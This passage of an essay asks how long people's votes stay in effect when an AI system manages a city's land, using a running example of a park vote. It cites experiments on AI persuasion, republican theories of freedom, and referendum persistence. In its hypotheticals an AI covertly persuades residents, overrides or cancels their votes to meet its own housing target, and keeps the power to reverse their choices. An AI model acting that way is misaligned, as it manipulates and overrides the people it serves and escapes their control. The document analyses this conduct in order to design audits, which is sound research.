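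In 15 further runs, on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts stopped objecting to the topic and watched it again. The topic returned in 5 of the 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, and in 11 of the 15 for accounts that had only skipped videos. A topic counted as returned if the account got significantly more videos on it than an identical account that kept objecting, so smaller returns would have gone undetected.

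Someone who asked an app to keep betting videos away and then watches one more may have changed their mind, or may have given in. If they changed their mind, the return of betting videos reflects their new choice. If they gave in, the app has let a momentary response override a deliberate choice. Automated accounts can't change their minds, and people's viewing data look the same in both cases.

Checking that a control exists doesn't show whether a user's choice affects the outcome. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users change how recommendations work, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) finds that the official audits overlook how users experience these controls. The audit reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ.

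Even a platform's own choice can backfire. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese video app that wanted its users to sleep more. For about a week, the app gave a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among users randomly assigned to the boost, and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later.

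Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned from people's responses to the celebrities and then served them more entertainment. As evidence, they report that the mix of videos stayed different for eight weeks, while live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed doesn't control, didn't change. Users also watched a larger share of what the app offered them, so their tastes may have shifted too. The reminders were meant to get people to bed earlier. The experiment measured only the total effect, so the reminders may have sent some people to bed while the recommender kept others up.

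### Changing the voters' minds

An AI system with the goal of getting flats built on the plot could also leave the park alone and influence the residents. For two years, its answers to their questions emphasise crime in parks and rising rents. In year three they vote again, choose housing and get it. The second vote made a difference, since the park would have stayed if the residents had voted to keep it, but the system may have caused them to choose housing.

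An auditor can measure how much the system's messages contributed by holding them fixed. The auditor repeats the park win but gives residents the messages they would have received after a housing win, when the system has its flats and no reason to talk about parks. If the park then survives the second vote in 80 of 100 runs, compared with 20 of 100 when the system campaigns, the campaign accounts for 60 percentage points of the loss.

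Experiments suggest that an AI can move people this much only under some conditions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against the views of a randomly chosen group on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments would shift a yes-or-no ballot by 1 point and the open conversation by 21.

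Part of the reason is that 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. People also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. The researchers deliberately kept its instructions restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company's chatbot might be more persuasive.

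### How long the persuasion lasts

Open persuasion is strong at first and then fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people in text conversations on political issues, and followed up with 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had included a similar follow-up after one month. Velez and colleagues also ran a side test in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is a small study in which a chatbot tried to shift people's moral judgments.

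| Experiment | Effect at once | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 0.107 (index) | 0.128 after two weeks | All |
| Velez and colleagues, side test | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Not given here | After one month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months | 14% |
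| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after a median of ten months | 5% |

The apparent growth in the moral study means little, because the later difference was only just statistically significant. The other results don't fit a constant half-life. If 39 percent of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01 percent would be left after ten months, far below the 14 percent that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Persuasion may fade fast at first and then slowly. But the experiments used different models and topics, and the ten-month effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

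The fading of persuasion gives the residents little protection, because they vote on a single day. If an AI system persuades them a week before the vote, the effect only has to last a week, and the flats will stand long after the residents have returned to their old opinion. Something similar happened in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on charity, where people who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the first donation.

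### When a persuaded vote is still a revision

A neighbour who changes people's minds about the park hasn't taken away their votes. If an AI's claims are true and relevant, and the residents have time to check them and hear replies, they can still refuse. If they learned that the park had doubled asthma attacks, for example, their second vote would be better informed than their first. On this view, honest argument leaves the decision with the residents, whether it comes from a neighbour or an AI.

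Some conversations with an AI may even make people better at deciding. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 participants, a reflective dialogue with an AI raised people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size two weeks later. However, this result is based on a humility score and doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

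The opposing case starts with the system choosing which true things to mention. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in an average AI conversation. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Residents facing such a system would have trouble checking even an honest case, let alone noticing what it left out.

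Velez and colleagues' open conversations also moved people in both directions, making supporters of basic income less favourable to it and opponents more favourable. We would expect this if each side were learning the other's arguments, which is no bad thing. But it also means that whoever chooses which side the chatbot argues has a large influence on the views people end up with.

An auditor could therefore rerun the second vote with the same system arguing just as honestly for the park. If the residents choose flats both times, the choice is theirs, and it counts as a revision. If they choose whatever the system argues for, the system's goal determines what happens to the plot. Honesty matters because lies would give the residents false reasons for their choice, but it isn't enough to make the decision theirs.

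A gifted human campaigner might also fail this standard by being able to win from either side, but human campaigners usually face others of similar ability. Among 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects, Hackenburg and colleagues found none that exceeded the average for AI. An equally capable AI on the park's side might restore the balance. However, each participant in their experiments talked to one persuader at a time, so the results don't show whether two opposing systems would leave people closer to their own judgment.

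Another approach is to remove the system's reason to persuade. Farquhar and colleagues treat political beliefs as a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. They propose scoring each action as though people's beliefs were what they would have been after some default action. Flats that the system could get only by changing minds would then add nothing to its score. It could still change minds by accident, so the method is safe only if such side effects rarely do harm. The late-night video app's reminders are a warning, since they were meant to send people to bed.

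## Whether an effect must last for people to be in control

Two auditors can agree on an effect curve and still disagree about whether the residents were in control. Both accept that the vote for the park made a large difference after a month and almost none after five years. One concludes that the residents had control of the plot at first and lost it later. The other concludes that they never had control, because the AI system could always do what it liked with the plot. More measurements won't settle this, since the auditors disagree about what control is.

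### Influence when people choose

On the simplest view, people control an outcome if their choice brings it about, whatever happens afterwards. The philosopher Kearns proposes that someone controls a state of affairs to the extent that wanting or intending it causes it in the normal way and makes it probable. A tightrope walker's intention to cross both causes his crossing and makes it likely. He controls his walk even though, once he steps off, the rope hangs as it did before.

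Some public choices have only temporary effects. Suppose residents vote on an ice sculpture for the winter festival and choose a swan over a bear. By April the swan has melted into a puddle, much the same as the bear would have left. If control required every effect to last, we would have to deny that the residents chose the sculpture.

Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, gives a political version of this view. People control policy in some area if any policy they collectively wanted there would go into effect. They can therefore have control before they want any particular policy. In one example, an autocrat can dismiss the head of the central bank at will but has no opinion about monetary policy. He still controls it, because the banker would adopt whatever policy the autocrat came to favour. A comatose autocrat controls nothing, because he can't form a wish for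 the banker to follow.

This definition requires a policy to take effect but sets no minimum time for it to stay in effect. An AI system could meet it by opening every park the residents vote for and closing each one a month later. A defender of the definition could reply with another of Ingham's examples. A man who knows nothing about finance may control which shares he owns but not when he can retire, because a dishonest adviser talks him into buying bad shares. On this view, the residents similarly controlled whether the park opened but not how the plot was used five years later.

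That is correct, but it concedes most of the point. If the residents wanted a place for their children to play throughout childhood, controlling the opening did not give them control over what they voted for. The defender still has to ask how long the effect lasts, now as part of describing the outcome.

### Influence that follows a direction

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that influence becomes control only when it imposes a direction on a process. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, explains this with a busy road junction. A man waving his hands in the middle influences the traffic but only causes chaos, while a police officer waving from the same spot controls it because the officer's signals give the traffic a pattern.

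This kind of control doesn't need lasting effects. A thermostat might turn on the heating for ten minutes in the morning, and by evening those ten minutes make no difference to the temperature. The thermostat still controls the temperature all day because it responds each time the room cools. Tenants control the temperature through the thermostat if they can set the dial, but not if the landlord has locked it, even if the room is warm enough for them.

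Residents could control the park's opening hours by voting every year. Yearly votes would work less well for the park itself, because trees take decades to grow and people get tired of voting.

Pettit also holds that citizens in a democracy should share equally in influencing the government, and should steer it in a direction that each of them is actually disposed to accept, apart from fanatics who insist on special treatment. Ingham doubts that any such direction exists in a society that includes both hedge fund managers and assembly-line workers. He also argues that Pettit's detailed model of democracy delivers something weaker, a government that respects every principle all its citizens share. Such a government can adopt a policy that every citizen rejects, as long as each rejects it because of a principle that some of the others don't hold.

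Ingham shows that it can even respond the wrong way when someone changes her mind. His example is about principles of justice, but it also applies to the plot. Suppose the AI system must respect any principle that both Ana and Ben accept, and may otherwise do what it prefers. It ranks flats first, then half flats and half park, then a full park.

Ana's only principle is that the neighbourhood needs somewhere green to sit, which rules out building flats on the whole plot. Ben agrees, but also thinks the city should never build on open land, which rules out everything except a full park. So the system chooses a mixture of park and flats, and Ben objects. Later he gives up both principles and decides that the two sides of the ballot should get equal shares of the land. He now approves of the mixture. But he and Ana no longer share a principle, so the system covers the plot with flats, which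 both of them reject.

Ingham proves that when there are at least three options, a government that respects all shared principles can rule out such responses only if one citizen is a dictator, meaning that the government never chooses an option she finds unacceptable. Of these requirements, he thinks the ban on such responses is probably the one to give up. An auditor should still test for them by changing what residents think after the vote, because a test that changes only the vote would miss this one.

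### Open to reversal at will

Suppose the AI system keeps the park open for as long as anyone checks, but could close it at any time. The effect curve never falls, but according to republican theorists, who define freedom as the absence of domination, the residents still have the park only by the system's permission.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) hold that a person is free to make a choice to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with it. Anyone who has that ability dominates the person, even without using it. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave can do as he pleases, but only while the master stays kind. Wives in nineteenth-century Britain and America were in a similar position, because a gentle husband had the same legal powers as a cruel one.

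Interference doesn't dominate people if they control it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes an example of Pettit's in which someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet, with instructions to return it only on 24 hours' notice. A friend who insists on the delay is following the drinker's instructions, but would be dominating the drinker if they held back the key purely out of concern for the drinker's health.

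An ordinary effect curve can't detect domination, because every run uses the AI system with the goals it happens to have. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison with other goals and record the worst result:

$$R(t) = \min_{g \in G} D_g(t)$$

Here $D_g(t)$ is the effect of the vote at time $t$ when the system has goal $g$, and $G$ is the set of goals the auditor tries. Suppose the plot always follows the vote under the system's present goals, but becomes flats regardless of the vote once the system prefers flats. Then $D(t)$ is 1 and $R(t)$ is 0.

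One such test would not be enough to show that the residents are free. Pettit (2026) points out in *Domination and Subordination* that the republican tradition was always concerned with the free person and not the free choice. A system that couldn't interfere with the residents' decision about the park but could interfere with all their other decisions would still dominate them.

### Whether anyone could be free in this sense

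Simpson objects that if the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, nobody can be free. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to coerce the slave on his own, but any two could together, so the slave depends on their goodwill just as he would with one master.

The same problem arises for citizens. On Pettit's theory, a government dominates its citizens unless they can resist it. But people who can join forces against a government can also join forces against any one neighbour, and only their own choice restrains them. Simpson concludes that everyone in society is dominated by somebody, and that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

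Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might cooperate are not necessarily able to. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could attack her if they worked together. But two who want to can't do so until each knows that the other wants to and both know when and where to meet. Sounding out a neighbour about this would be risky in a healthy society.

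In an early twentieth-century café in the American South, by contrast, white customers could all know that the others would help throw out a Black customer. They dominated him even if nobody tried to remove him. Lovett and Pettit think citizens can likewise all know that others would help resist an abusive government, though perhaps not where people are intimidated or apathetic.

*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) supports this with a simple game. Two people can block someone's choice only if both help, and each loses $c$ by helping. Blocking it is worth $v_1$ to one and $v_2$ to the other. Even if both values exceed $c$ and both people know it, they can be stuck in an equilibrium where neither helps because each correctly expects the other not to. On Ingham and Lovett's account, a group has a real ability to interfere only if its members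 would do so whenever they all cared enough.

These replies explain how people can be free even though a crowd could interfere with them, but they don't extend to a single AI system that controls the city's land. Ingham and Lovett note that single agents are different, because one that can interfere will normally do so if it cares enough. Many copies of one AI model may be no safer than a single system, because copies that share instructions and can message each other could easily have the common knowledge that the jogger's neighbours lack.

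The auditor also has to decide which goals belong in $G$, because including every conceivable goal would make $R(t)$ zero for everybody. Somebody might want to keep a housemate indoors badly enough to go to prison for it, but nobody thinks this possibility makes the housemate unfree. Ingham and Lovett call a possible set of preferences "ignorable" if making it common knowledge that the agent doesn't have them would not change anybody's behavior.

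A husband's legal power to stop his wife from working is not ignorable in this sense. She may be certain he would never use it, but employers who are less sure won't try to recruit her, so she has less reason to train.

By this standard, a preference for flats belongs in $G$ if developers are buying land next to the park in case the AI system changes course, or if residents word their ballots to suit it. The standard seems to fail when people are complacent. If the residents all assume that the system will never want flats, and all know that the others assume it too, then confirming this would change nothing, and the preference would count as ignorable however easily the system could acquire it. An auditor would do better to choose the goals in $G$ from evidence about how AI systems behave and how their behaviour changes with further training.

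Theorists also differ on whether control must be robust. Ingham and Lovett call citizens' control over officials robust if it works on all officials except those with ignorable preferences. Ingham's 2016 definition requires only that policy would follow people's wishes, which can be true because of what the officials happen to be like. An obedient central banker would satisfy it whether the obedience came from devotion or from fear of dismissal.

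The weaker definition seems right about whether people have control now, while robustness concerns whether they can count on keeping it. Ingham gives a reason to care about robustness: a billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves its editors alone still has power that matters, because he may not stay indifferent. Similarly, an AI system that has no preference about the plot this year may develop one later.

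### Governing through commitments

The law professor Jed Rubenfeld gives a different reason for wanting decisions to last. His book *Freedom and Time* (2001) argues that a nation governs itself by making lasting commitments and living up to them, not by following whatever its people want at present. In a review, Chemerinsky calls the book ambitious because it tries to justify both the authority of the US Constitution and the power of judges to review laws.

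People can achieve some outcomes only if they can commit themselves. The residents can get a park full of mature oaks through annual votes only if voters in most years don't change the earlier decision to plant them.

Michael Bratman has made a similar case about individuals. In his theory, an intention is part of a plan that a person doesn't reconsider without good reason, and this stability allows people to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Luca Ferrero describes a decision about the future as a division of labour, in which the earlier self deliberates and the later self normally accepts the result as it would accept an expert's judgment. The earlier self can lose this authority, for example if the situation differs from the one it considered. Ferrero contrasts this with manipulating one's later self, for example by arranging a penalty for not following through.

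A choice can therefore last for a good or a bad reason. If the park survives because later residents treat the earlier vote as settling the matter, they are governing themselves. The park would last just as long if the AI system prevented a second vote, but the residents would have lost control of the plot.

Making a commitment official doesn't guarantee it will last. Levinson (2011) asks why we should expect an institution that protects a commitment to be more stable than the commitment itself. The residents could write the park into the city charter, but an AI system that can ignore their vote may also be able to ignore the charter. Something else would have to make the system comply, such as officials who can cut off its access to the budget.

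### The dead and the living

Lasting commitments can also let the dead rule the living. In *The Moment and the Millennium*, Rubenfeld (1998) traces this complaint to eighteenth-century writers, although he rejects the idea of freedom behind it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from European mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who agreed to it have died.

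Rousseau had argued more strictly, in a draft of *The Social Contract*, that the will directing the state must be the will of the present moment. Turgot objected to charitable endowments that tied up property forever. He remarked that if every dead person had kept a tombstone, people would have had to knock the tombstones down to find land to farm.

The same worry applies to constitutions, as Stephen Holmes discusses in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). If government rests on consent, it is hard to see how a convention two centuries ago could pre-empt the consent of people living now. John Locke argued that people who accept an inheritance also accept its terms, but few residents can refuse to inherit their city's laws. Dorf (2012) finds ground rules such as terms of office fairly easy to justify, because their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. A constitution that makes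 particular rights hard to change needs further justification.

A better reply is that the dead don't rule the living if the living can change what they inherit. A park that today's residents can close by a simple majority is only a starting point for them. If closing it takes a three-quarters majority, the people who voted for the park keep some power after their deaths.

Jefferson's argument also doesn't justify an AI system cancelling old votes. He wanted power to pass from the dead to the living, but a system that cancels a forty-year-old vote on its own initiative takes that power for itself.

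### Lasting as long as people meant it to

These arguments suggest a requirement weaker than permanence. People are in control of an outcome they chose if the effect of their choice lasts as long as they meant it to. They are also in control if the effect ends sooner because they revised the choice or because of something not directed against it.

The exception for undirected causes reflects how we ordinarily talk about control. The encyclopedia entry *Control* points out that a driver can be in control of a car while depending on its engine to work. We can test whether a cause was directed against a choice by asking whether it would have arisen just as often if people had chosen differently. A flood would have come whichever side won the vote, but an AI system that closes a park to meet its housing target would have had no reason to intervene if housing had won.

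The requirement and the effect curve can lead to different verdicts. In the hundred pairs of cities, 48 of the cities where the park won had no park five years later, and 50 of the cities where housing won did. Suppose an auditor traces each of these results to its cause.

| What overturned the vote | After a park win | After a housing win |
|---|---|---|
| The residents revised it | 9 | 8 |
| A flood or another undirected cause | 5 | 4 |
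| The AI system's own decisions | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 48 | 50 |

The residents then lost control to the system in 34 of the cities where the park had won and 38 of the cities where housing had won. If they had revised the vote themselves in all 98 cities, $D(t)$ at five years would still be 0.02, but they would have stayed in control throughout.

Few ballot papers state how long the result should last. People who vote for a park presumably want it for more than a month but don't expect it to last forever. The vaguer their intention, the easier it is to argue that a system has already done what they asked.

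The requirement also excuses drift. Context compaction can drop a vote for housing from an agent's record as easily as a vote for a park, so it isn't directed against either. But a driver whose brakes fail loses control of the car even though nobody has taken it from her. So the exception for undirected causes can show that nobody took control from the residents, but not that they still have it. This hardly matters with a flood, since nobody could have given them control over the weather. But somebody could have built a system that retains its instructions, so an auditor should count it as a failure when the system loses them.

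Finally, a system that could reverse every vote but never does would pass, just as a slave with a kindly master can do as he pleases even though the master could stop him. An auditor who cares about domination would also need to measure $R(t)$.

### Testing the views on particular cases

The views agree that the residents controlled the ice sculpture, because they knew it would melt and nobody chose to melt it. They also agree that people control a law that ends on a date they set. If the residents ban cars from the street beside the park for two years, the ban's end is part of what they chose. An AI system would override them by keeping the ban for a third year, just as it would by dropping it after the first. Jefferson's 19-year limit is different, because it would end every law whether or not anyone wanted that law to end.

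They disagree about other cases. The table shows whether the residents are in control on each view.

| Case | Influence at the choice | Accepted direction | No domination | Lasting commitments | Lasts as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system soon closes a park that residents still want | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The system keeps the park but could close it at will | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
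| The system follows a vote that nobody remembers | Yes, at the time | If residents still accept it | If the system could not drop it | Doubtful | Yes |
| An assembly chosen by lot decides | Only over the setup | Yes, for Pettit | If residents can dissolve it | Over the setup | Over the setup |
| The system corrects a mistake | Yes | Yes | Only on residents' terms | If the vote rested on an error | No |

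Suppose that in 1985 the residents voted never to sell a certain well. Nobody remembers the vote, but the AI system still follows it. The people who voted got what they chose. Today's residents resemble Ingham's indifferent autocrat in that the system would sell the well if they asked, but unlike him they don't know there is a rule to change. Under the conditional requirement, they count as in control merely because they haven't revised the choice, which is too generous. They would have more control if the system told them about the rule whenever it affected a decision.

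*Democracy Setup and Control* (2007), a blog post, discusses assemblies of ordinary people chosen by lot. The members don't face re-election, so the public can't reward or punish them for what they decide. Pettit argues that the public still has a form of control, because it set up the assembly expecting a random sample to want what the public wants.

The post objects that this is control over the setup only. People who choose an assembly instead of letting the richest resident decide make a result they like more probable, but once they have set up the assembly, they can't influence its decision. Their control also doesn't depend on the members resembling them. A founder could pick people who will predictably decide the opposite of what he wants, and he would have just as much control over the result.

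That seems right, and an auditor could confirm it with two tests. Changing the procedure before the draw would affect the decision, but changing what the residents want after the draw would not. People who set an AI system's goals and then can't alter them are in the same position as the assembly's founders. However, a city can draw a new assembly each year, so later assemblies will reflect changes in public opinion. An AI system with fixed goals will keep reflecting the people who set them, even after they die.

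### An AI that corrects a mistake

Suppose the AI system tests the soil after the vote for the park, finds dangerous levels of lead, and keeps the plot closed. Nearly everyone who voted for the park would want it closed if they knew about the lead. Keeping it closed still fails the conditional requirement, because the system acted against the residents' choice and they have not revised it.

That verdict seems too strict. On Ferrero's account, the vote has lost some of its authority because the residents assumed the soil was safe. The alcohol cabinet example suggests how to amend the requirement. If the residents have told the system to halt work whenever it finds a health hazard, and can order it to continue, then it is acting on their terms. If it relies only on its own view of what is good for them, it dominates them even when it is right. It also matters whether they can undo what it does.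 They can still decide what happens to the plot if the system fences it off, but not if it sells the land to a developer.

Sometimes a system can't ask people, or can't ask without influencing the answer. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* proposes a way to define what a person would decide in such cases. It starts with the example of a computer program, whose code determines each step of the computation. A machine that altered the steps would no longer be running that program. People are different, because outside influences can lead the same person in very different directions, and a superintelligence might be able to change someone fundamentally.

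The essay therefore considers all the lives that a person could have led under different influences. It excludes those in which something rewrites the person's mind and keeps those in which, for example, there is no superintelligence or the person's thinking improves only in mild and harmless ways. The person's decisions across those lives, taken together, count as their own decision. Nothing that happens in the real world can change this set of lives, so a superintelligence can't influence the decision without breaking the rules of the exercise. It can't replace the decision either, because a process that doesn't depend on how the person would decide isn't following that person's decisions.

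On this view, the residents themselves would be closing the plot if they would choose to close it in those lives. But someone has to judge which lives count. The essay mostly leaves that judgment to the people living those lives, which is circular and could allow more than one consistent answer.

The residents also cannot inspect lives they never led. If the system told them that they would have chosen flats in those lives, they would have to rely on its honesty, much as the slave relies on his master's kindness.

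One commenter on the essay objects that people are more likely to lose their free will by deferring to the AI and letting their own skills decline. The reply is that a person's hypothetical decisions would be enough to improve their abilities. That may be true of the people in the hypothetical lives, but the actual residents need the skill to notice when the system has misjudged them. The system doesn't need to consult hypothetical lives to deal with the lead, since it can fence off the plot, publish the soil tests and hold another vote.

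## How the length of an audit changes the verdict

An auditor checking whether a vote worked has to pick a last date to check, and that choice alone can decide the verdict. Three votes in the same city illustrate this. The first is the park vote, whose effect fades, as in the hundred pairs of cities. The second pays for cleaning up a polluted river so that people can swim in it. The third keeps a branch library open, but the AI system closes it three years later. The table gives each vote's effect, $D(t)$, and applies a pass mark of 0.25.

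| Vote | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park (fading) | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| River (slow to start) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Library (reversed in year three) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Votes that pass | Park, library | All three | River |

A one-month audit fails the river vote, the only vote that still makes a difference after five years. A one-year audit passes every vote. A five-year audit fails the library vote as badly as if the library had never opened. A company that sells such systems could therefore make its product look better by choosing the length of the audit, without falsifying any numbers.

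The verdict also depends on the pass mark. At 0.35, the park vote would fail at one year and the other two would still pass. But no pass mark can fix the one-month audit, because the river vote has by far the smallest effect of the three at that point.

Real votes can take effect as slowly as the river vote. In *The Effectiveness of Local Conservation Ballots*, Hogan, Frank and colleagues (2025) used birdwatchers' records to compare US places on either side of the approval threshold for ballot measures that fund land conservation. Approved measures made birds modestly more abundant, and the gains built up over ten years. An audit after the first year would probably have found very little.

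### Averages and discounted sums

An auditor can avoid relying on one date by adding up the whole curve. Dividing the total by five years gives an average effect. The auditor can also give later years less weight, as economists often do, by calculating

$$\int_0^T e^{-\delta t} D(t)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the audit horizon and $\delta$ is the yearly discount rate. These are the results over five years, leaving out the first month. They assume that the park and river curves run straight between the measured dates and that the library's effect stays at 0.90 until it closes.

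| Vote | Extra years of the chosen outcome | Average effect | Extra years, discounted at 5% | Extra years, discounted at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| River | 2.6 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Library | 2.6 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The river and the library have the same average, even though after five years people can usually swim in the river, while the library has been shut for two years. An average doesn't depend on the order in which things happen, so it can be the same for an effect that is still growing and one that has ended.

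The park vote narrowly fails on its average. If the auditor included the first month and assumed that the effect rose steadily from zero, the average would be just over 0.25 and the vote would pass. The verdict would then depend on a month nobody measured, which would make it hard to defend.

Discounting gives earlier benefits more weight, and there can be good reasons for that. For example, some residents will move away or die, and would rather have the library now. But the ranking depends on the discount rate. At 5 percent, the library comes slightly ahead of the river. At 50 percent, a benefit loses half its weight for every 1.4 years of delay, and the river is worth about as much as the park.

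Heavy discounting also makes late reversals seem to matter less. Without discounting, closing the library after three years removes 41 percent of its five-year contribution, but at the 50 percent rate it removes only 16 percent. If an operator scored an AI system this way, the system would lose little by cancelling a decision late. It is safer to publish the curve next to any single number and to compare the curve with how long people meant the choice to last.

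### Close referendums since 1900

For some public decisions, even five years is a very short audit. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that US voters decided in close referendums since 1900.

Freitas-Groff used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. A policy that wins 50.5 percent of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.5 percent, but only the first becomes law. If the policies that narrowly passed differ decades later from those that narrowly failed, the result of the referendum is probably the reason.

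Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. About 60 points of the original 100-point difference had disappeared. Repeals account for roughly 20 of those points, and the other 40 come from rejected policies that later became law, mostly within a few decades. An auditor who counted only repeals would miss most of the loss, as in the park example.

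Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. The effect levels off, so more of it remains after a century than the 25 points a constant half-life would leave. Extrapolating beyond the data gives an estimate of at least 100 years for the average extra time in force. Charities that compare the value of political campaigns had typically assumed about five years.

The result also depends on which choice the auditor tests. These figures are for passing a proposal that is already on the ballot, when its supporters may try again if they lose. Getting a neglected proposal onto the ballot and passing it has a larger effect, around 60 points, because without that campaign there might have been no later attempts.

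Supporters of land conservation often try again after losing a vote. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied local referendums on preserving open land, the nearest real equivalent to the vote for the park. Places where a referendum barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed, and passed about 0.28 more. Very roughly, later votes made up for more than a quarter of the loss from a narrow defeat.

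The effect was long-lasting for important policies too. Neither a policy's forecast impact on the state budget nor its rated importance predicted how long the effect lasted. The pattern was similar across policy areas and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and referendums abroad also looked similar, though proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form.

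Freitas-Groff cautions that the main comparison doesn't cover policies with wide support. In a simulation, the effect of passing a policy with more than 55 percent support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because such a policy is more likely to become law eventually even if it fails the first time. In Barry's terms, more of its supporters' success is due to luck.

Freitas-Groff attributes the long effects to people no longer paying attention. Interest in an issue peaks around the referendum and then falls, and few people later try to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. Policies that affected more people, or that had more news coverage before the campaign, had less persistent effects. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built up their own support. Many policies are therefore in force, or not,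 for reasons unrelated to what voters now want.

The results are less encouraging about human control than they first appear. A law that survives for a century because nobody has thought about it shows that its original voters had a lasting effect, but it gives today's voters little control. The study also records whether some version of a policy is in force, not whether it still achieves its purpose. By that measure, the federal minimum wage would count as fully persistent, even though inflation has eroded its value.

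### Close elections

Choices about who holds office last for a different reason. In *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2015), Fowler and Hall applied the same method to elections that a Democrat or a Republican barely won. In the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 2010, a narrow Republican win made the party 49 percentage points more likely to win the same seat at the next election, two years later. The effect fell to 34 points at the second election, 24 at the third and 9 at the fifth. In the Senate, where terms last six years, a single result continued to affect which party held the seat for 36 years.

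A Republican who barely won one of these elections was 39 points more likely to vote conservatively than a Democrat who barely won would have been in the same district. Fowler and Hall found no sign that members moved towards their voters' views over time.

The effect seems to depend on individual politicians who keep running for re-election. It lasted longer in races without an incumbent, probably because candidates in those races are younger. It disappeared much sooner in state legislatures with term limits.

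Near-ties like these show how long a result matters, but they aren't examples of the public getting what it wanted. Almost half of the voters wanted the other candidate, and a few hundred votes could have given the district a different representative for a decade. Some of these districts leaned heavily towards the losing party and still kept the winner for several terms.

### If an AI does the maintaining

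Freitas-Groff's explanation depends on what happens when nobody is paying attention. In a legislature, an old law usually stays in force, because repealing it takes a sponsor, a majority and time on the agenda.

An AI system that runs a city's land makes new decisions about the plot every day. It doesn't move on to other issues after the referendum, and changing course may take it almost no effort. If it has its own target, the public's loss of interest no longer protects the vote, because the people who would have objected have stopped watching. When a system removed a quarter of the gap each year, the park's budget increase had a half-life of 2.4 years, compared with about 50 years for US referendum results.

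The effect could last even longer than it does in a legislature if a different system carried out every standing decision, because none would lapse through neglect or a shortage of staff. Voters would then live indefinitely under old decisions they had forgotten, as with the well that nobody remembers voting about.

In the referendum data, the effect was still above 40 points at both 20 and 100 years, so a 20-year audit would have given a fair idea of the century. The effect might not level off in the same way under an AI system, so a long record of persistence under human government is weak evidence about persistence under AI. An auditor first needs to find out what the system does with a decision when nobody asks about it.

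### Effects that random events cancel

A simple formula gives a starting point for estimating how much of an effect lies beyond the end of an audit. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the value of trying to improve the far future survives the chance that something will cancel the effect. If cancelling events happen at a constant rate $r$, the chance that none has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, so

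$$D(t) = D(0)\,e^{-rt}, \qquad \int_0^\infty D(t)\,dt = \frac{D(0)}{r}$$

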